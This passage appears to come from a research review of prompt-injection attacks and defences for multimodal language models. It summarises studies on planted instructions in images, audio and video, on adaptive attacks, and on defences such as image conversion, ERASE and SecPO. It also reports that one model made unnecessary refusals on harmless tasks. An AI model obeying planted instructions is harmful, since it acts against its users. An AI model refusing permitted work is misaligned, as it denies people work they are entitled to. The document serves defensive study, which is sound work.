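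Their second experiment is more convincing. While the model was writing its answer, they shifted its activations along the direction the probe had found. Shifting one way made the model follow the planted instruction more often, and shifting the other way made it follow the user more often. A large enough shift toward the user stopped the model from carrying out planted instructions in all three modalities. But accuracy on the user's question did not fully return to its level without an attack, so the shift also disrupted something the model needed for the task.

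### Why text has more authority than images

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test in which six models favoured instructions given as text over conflicting instructions given in images. The test gives the models hardly any evidence to weigh. If one instruction asks for a sentence about a cat and the other for a sentence about a dog, no facts favour either one. Each model had 420 trials, which varied the order of the instructions and which one came as an image. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the weakest preference for text, following the text instruction twice as often as the image one, and Kimi-K2.6 had the strongest, following it 300 times as often.

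To find out where this gap comes from, they gave documents with planted instructions to four open models before and after instruction tuning. The attack success rates (ASR) were:

| Model | Planted in text, before → after | Planted in an image, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
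| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B fit the explanation well, since tuning made them follow instructions in text much more often but hardly changed how often they followed instructions in images. The other two models fit less well, because InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of almost 48 points before tuning, and in Qwen3.5-0.8B the two rates rose by similar amounts. The "before" and "after" versions also differ in all the training that followed pretraining, so the comparison shows only a correlation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A very low rate for images could also mean that a small model can't read the document well enough to carry out the instruction.

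Next they tried to close the gap deliberately by fine-tuning three other models to answer 12,379 ordinary prompts that had been turned into images. None of the examples contained an attack. Afterwards, the attack success rate for instructions planted in images rose by 13 to 19 points in every model.

The image encoder and connector stayed frozen, so the change must have been in how the language model used their output. It may have learned to give instructions in images more authority, or just to read them better. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison group on the same prompts as text or measure the ASR for text afterwards, so some of the increase could come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions in general.

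### What this means for balancing methods

The fine-tuning seems to have removed some of the protection that models get from neglecting instructions in images. Other training may do the same unintentionally. For example, Zhang and colleagues expect a smaller gap in models trained to operate graphical interfaces.

But their experiment doesn't test gradient blending or modality dropout, because they neither reweighted separate losses nor removed inputs at random. They used the usual loss, and the model learned the new behaviour from examples in which every prompt was an image and every target answer followed the image's instructions.

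The effect of a balancing method would probably depend on the training data too. If the images are photographs and all the instructions are in the text, rewarding a model for using the photographs gives it little reason to obey writing in them. Modality dropout looks riskier with screenshots and scanned forms. If training removes the user's text but keeps the target answer, the writing in the image may be the only clue left to what the user wanted. That would resemble the fine-tuning that made the three models more vulnerable.

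Training on instructions in images can also make a model safer, if some of the examples teach it when not to follow them. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two Qwen3-VL models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system prompt above the user. Each system prompt set a simple rule, such as the number of paragraphs in the reply, and half of the user requests conflicted with that rule. A program checked the replies, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that followed the higher-ranking instruction in a conflict.

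Their safety tests used harmful requests from the user, known as jailbreaks, so these results bear only indirectly on instructions planted by someone else. The table gives the ASR for the 4B model, with safety rules in the system prompt throughout:

| Training | Request readable in the image | Request split between image and text | Split request that needs decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
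| Text requests | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Image requests | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Text and image requests | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Image requests, no conflicts | 0.0% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

The two versions trained only on image requests make the most useful comparison. On the two harder tests, training without conflicts left the ASR about where it was with no training, while training with conflicts cut it to below 10%. On the easiest test the version without conflicts did better, which is hard to explain. The benefit of conflicts also didn't extend to every case. In the 8B model, the hardest attack succeeded 15.3% of the time after training on text and images, compared with 10.6% with the safety rules alone. (These rates count only the requests that the model managed to decode, and the trained model decoded more of them.)

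Neither gradient blending nor modality dropout adds conflicts of this kind to training. A model could balance images and text perfectly without ever having trained on an instruction that it should read but not follow.

### Turning untrusted text into images

Zhang and colleagues also use the gap as a defence that needs no training. Their system leaves the user's request and the system prompt as text, but converts untrusted documents and all tool results into images before the model reads them. The model can still use the content, but it is less likely to follow instructions planted there.

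The defence was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools for tasks such as banking and travel. Against seven fixed attacks, it reduced the attack success rate from 29.2% to 7.7% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker can learn from failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected adaptive attacks, which attackers refine against the system they are trying to break. Some came from two automated methods and others from seven human experts, who worked for 144 hours in total. They tried the whole pool on the banking tasks and counted a case as compromised if any attack succeeded:

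| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The defence helped the first three models a great deal but the other three very little. Each model's percentages are based on 42 or 45 cases, so the reduction for each of the last three is a single case.

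Oddly, Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited most even though it had the weakest preference for text in the conflict test, while Kimi-K2.6 had the strongest and was still compromised in 40% of cases. If the preference for text fully explained the results, we would expect the reverse. The mismatch may arise because the conflict test forces a choice between two instructions, whereas an agent can obey a planted instruction and still finish the user's task. Other differences between the models also affect how well they resist injection.

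Converting text to images can lower success rates and makes tasks more expensive. On a software-repair benchmark, the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini fell by 9 and 10 percentage points, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed the same. An edit to a program fails if the model misreads even one character of the line it is replacing. On customer-service tasks, success rates fell by only about one or two points. The cost per task rose by roughly 26% to 55% across the three models and two benchmarks tested.

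The defence offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned document. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used adaptive attacks in images to make models call a tool without the user's authorisation. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of three simple defences, based on warnings or added instructions, brought the rate close to zero for all three models.

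### Training a model to answer as if the injection were blank

A more direct remedy is to train on attacked media and teach the model to answer the user anyway. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, do this with a method called ERASE. It needs to know during training where the planted instruction is, but not afterwards. Each training step works as follows:

1. Copy the attacked media and blank only the region with the planted instruction, using a white patch for images, silence for audio or black frames for video.
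2. Give the attacked version to the model being trained, and let it write an answer.
3. Give the blanked version to a frozen copy of the original model. At each point in that answer, record the probabilities it gives to the next token.
4. Adjust the trained model so that its own probabilities at each point move towards those of the frozen copy.

If $q$ is the user's request, $\tilde m$ the attacked media, $\bar m$ the blanked copy and $y$ the answer, the loss is

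$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid q, \bar m, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \tilde m, y_{<t})\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training.

Suppose the user asks which animal a clip features. With the planted region silenced, the frozen model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2. With the attack audible, the model being trained gives "dog" 0.3, "cat" 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 to a word that would begin to carry out the planted instruction. The loss is 0.92, and it reaches zero only when the model being trained matches the frozen model's probabilities despite the attack. Where the attack doesn't change the original model's predictions, the loss starts at zero, so at first training doesn't directly push those predictions to change.

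Modality dropout blanks inputs to the model being trained, so it prepares the model only for missing inputs. ERASE blanks the misleading content only for the frozen copy. The model being trained still receives that content, so it learns to give the right answer while the attack is present.

Hong and colleagues tested ERASE on the ARGUS benchmark. ARGUS is also the name of a defence that shifts the model's activations as it answers, and it served as one of the baselines. The others in the table all involve fine-tuning:

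- Meta-SecAlign uses DPO, a form of preference training, to make the answer to the user more likely than the answer to the planted instruction.
- GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method.
- SecOPD, like ERASE, trains the model to match another set of predictions token by token, but its developers designed it for attacks in text.

For each modality, the table shows how often Qwen2.5-Omni-3B followed the planted instruction at least partly, and how often it answered the user's question correctly under attack:

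| Method | Audio: followed | Audio: correct | Image: followed | Image: correct | Video: followed | Video: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.4% | 25.9% | 4.8% | 42.6% | 29.0% | 20.2% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 0.8% | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 10.5% | 32.3% | 2.3% | 46.8% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 0.1% | 35.3% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% | 58.5% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 36.6% |
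| ERASE | 0.0% | 60.1% | 0.0% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 39.4% |

Without an attack, the undefended model correctly answered 60.6% of the audio questions, 51.7% of the image questions and 38.0% of the video questions. ERASE therefore kept nearly all of that accuracy on audio and slightly exceeded it on images and video.

ERASE and SecOPD both blocked the attack completely. ERASE was 1.6 to 2.8 points more accurate, except on audio in the 7B model, where SecOPD was slightly better (64.2% against 63.4%). Attack success rate alone is a poor measure of harm, because the undefended model followed attacks in images less than 5% of the time but still lost nine points of accuracy.

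Hong and colleagues also measured how much the model's predictions changed when they blanked the planted region. On audio, this dependence was 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS stopped the model from obeying the planted speech, but the speech still affected its answers. A low score is not always desirable, though, because a model that noticed the attack and warned the user would score as highly dependent even if it didn't obey the instruction.

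The blanked copy was a better reference than the original, unattacked clip. When the original was the reference for audio, the attack still failed, but the model's error rate in ordinary speech recognition rose from 7.9% before training to 22.1%, compared with 8.8% for ERASE. This is probably because a planted instruction makes the clip longer, and the blanked copy keeps that extra length.

Hong and colleagues tested ERASE on fixed attacks, and they say they haven't evaluated it against attacks adapted to the defence. They also tried 75 more varied instructions, which the model followed at most 0.4% of the time. Training requires separating the planted region from the rest of the media, which would be difficult if an instruction overlapped with content the user needed.

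### How defences hold up against adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks can defeat a model that resists fixed ones. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, and its ASR against fixed text attacks on AgentDojo was 2.2%. When an attacker was allowed up to 800 attempts per task, the ASR rose to 78.8%, close to the undefended model's 81.3%. On a different test, a version trained with SecOPD's original data had an adaptive ASR of 86.7%. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD had both scored almost perfectly in ERASE's comparison. The models and attacks were different, but even an ASR of zero on that benchmark doesn't guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker.

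Chen and colleagues made two changes to Meta-SecAlign. The first concerns its loss. DPO discourages the trained model from moving too far from the original model's behaviour on the same input. When that input contains an attack, the original model's behaviour is the problem. Their loss, called SecPO, instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour on the clean input:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid \tilde x)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid \tilde x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

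Here $a$ is the answer to the user, $b$ is the answer to the planted instruction, and $\tilde x$ and $x$ are the input with and without the attack. The first fraction is the trained model's preference for the user's answer under attack, and the second is the original model's preference without the attack. In DPO, both fractions would use $\tilde x$. For any single example, SecPO and DPO push the model in the same direction, but SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the attack most changed the original model's preference.

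The other change was to train on stronger attacks. An automated attacker tried up to 240 attacks per example against the current version of a small model, and training used the most successful one. Chen and colleagues saved these attacks and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B. In one adaptive test of that model, training on the stronger attacks reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%. On AgentDojo, the full method reduced the adaptive ASR to 8.8%. Average scores on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics were about the same as before training.

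SecPO was trained only on text attacks, but its protection carried over to images. Chen and colleagues tested this with the attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, allowing 1,600 attempts for each of three goals. The attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases against the undefended model, in 77% to 100% against Meta-SecAlign, and in none against SecPO. Accuracy on ordinary questions about document images fell only from 96.0% to 95.2%. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both SecPO and the attack, so a test by another group would be valuable.

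This is the best evidence that training can reduce authority without changing the balance between modalities, since the training data contained no images. A likely reason for the transfer is that the system puts untrusted material in a separate type of message, so the model can learn to ignore instructions based on where they come from, whatever form they take. The separate message type isn't enough by itself, because Meta-SecAlign uses the same one. Transfer from text also isn't guaranteed. In the 4B model that Sansoterra and colleagues trained, text examples made the model more resistant to two of the image attacks but more vulnerable to the hardest one.

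SecPO also depends on someone labelling the untrusted material correctly. It shares a limitation with ERASE, because both train a model to answer as if the planted text weren't there. If a user asks for a translation of a notice that contains an instruction, the model should translate the instruction too. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate goal, which their training data doesn't target.

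### Injection rates in commercial models

Developers' own tests show large improvements in 2026. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area of its safety tests for agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

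TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% in August for the three versions of GPT-5.6 when the instruction was hidden in content that an agent processed. Both companies have since released newer models.

These figures can't be compared directly, because attack success rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

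A model with a low rate can also be less useful. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of the difference to unnecessary refusals. They also note that developers keep secret how they train models at scale to resist injection. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any change in how these models balance text and images contributed to the improvement.

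### Attacks that contain no instruction

An attacker can also plant false information so that the model concludes for itself that a harmful action is necessary. Chen and colleagues expect more attacks of this kind. Reducing the authority of untrusted content may not stop them, because they contain no instruction for the model to ignore. To resist them, the model has to weigh the planted information as evidence and doubt it.

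Rebalancing could matter when one input contradicts another. Suppose an attacker's message tells an agent that a payment has failed, while a genuine screenshot of the account shows that it went through. A model that gave more weight to the image would be less likely to pay twice. But if the attacker had altered the screenshot and the message was genuine, the same change would make the model more likely to be fooled. The right weights depend on who could have tampered with each input, and neither gradient blending nor modality dropout uses that information.
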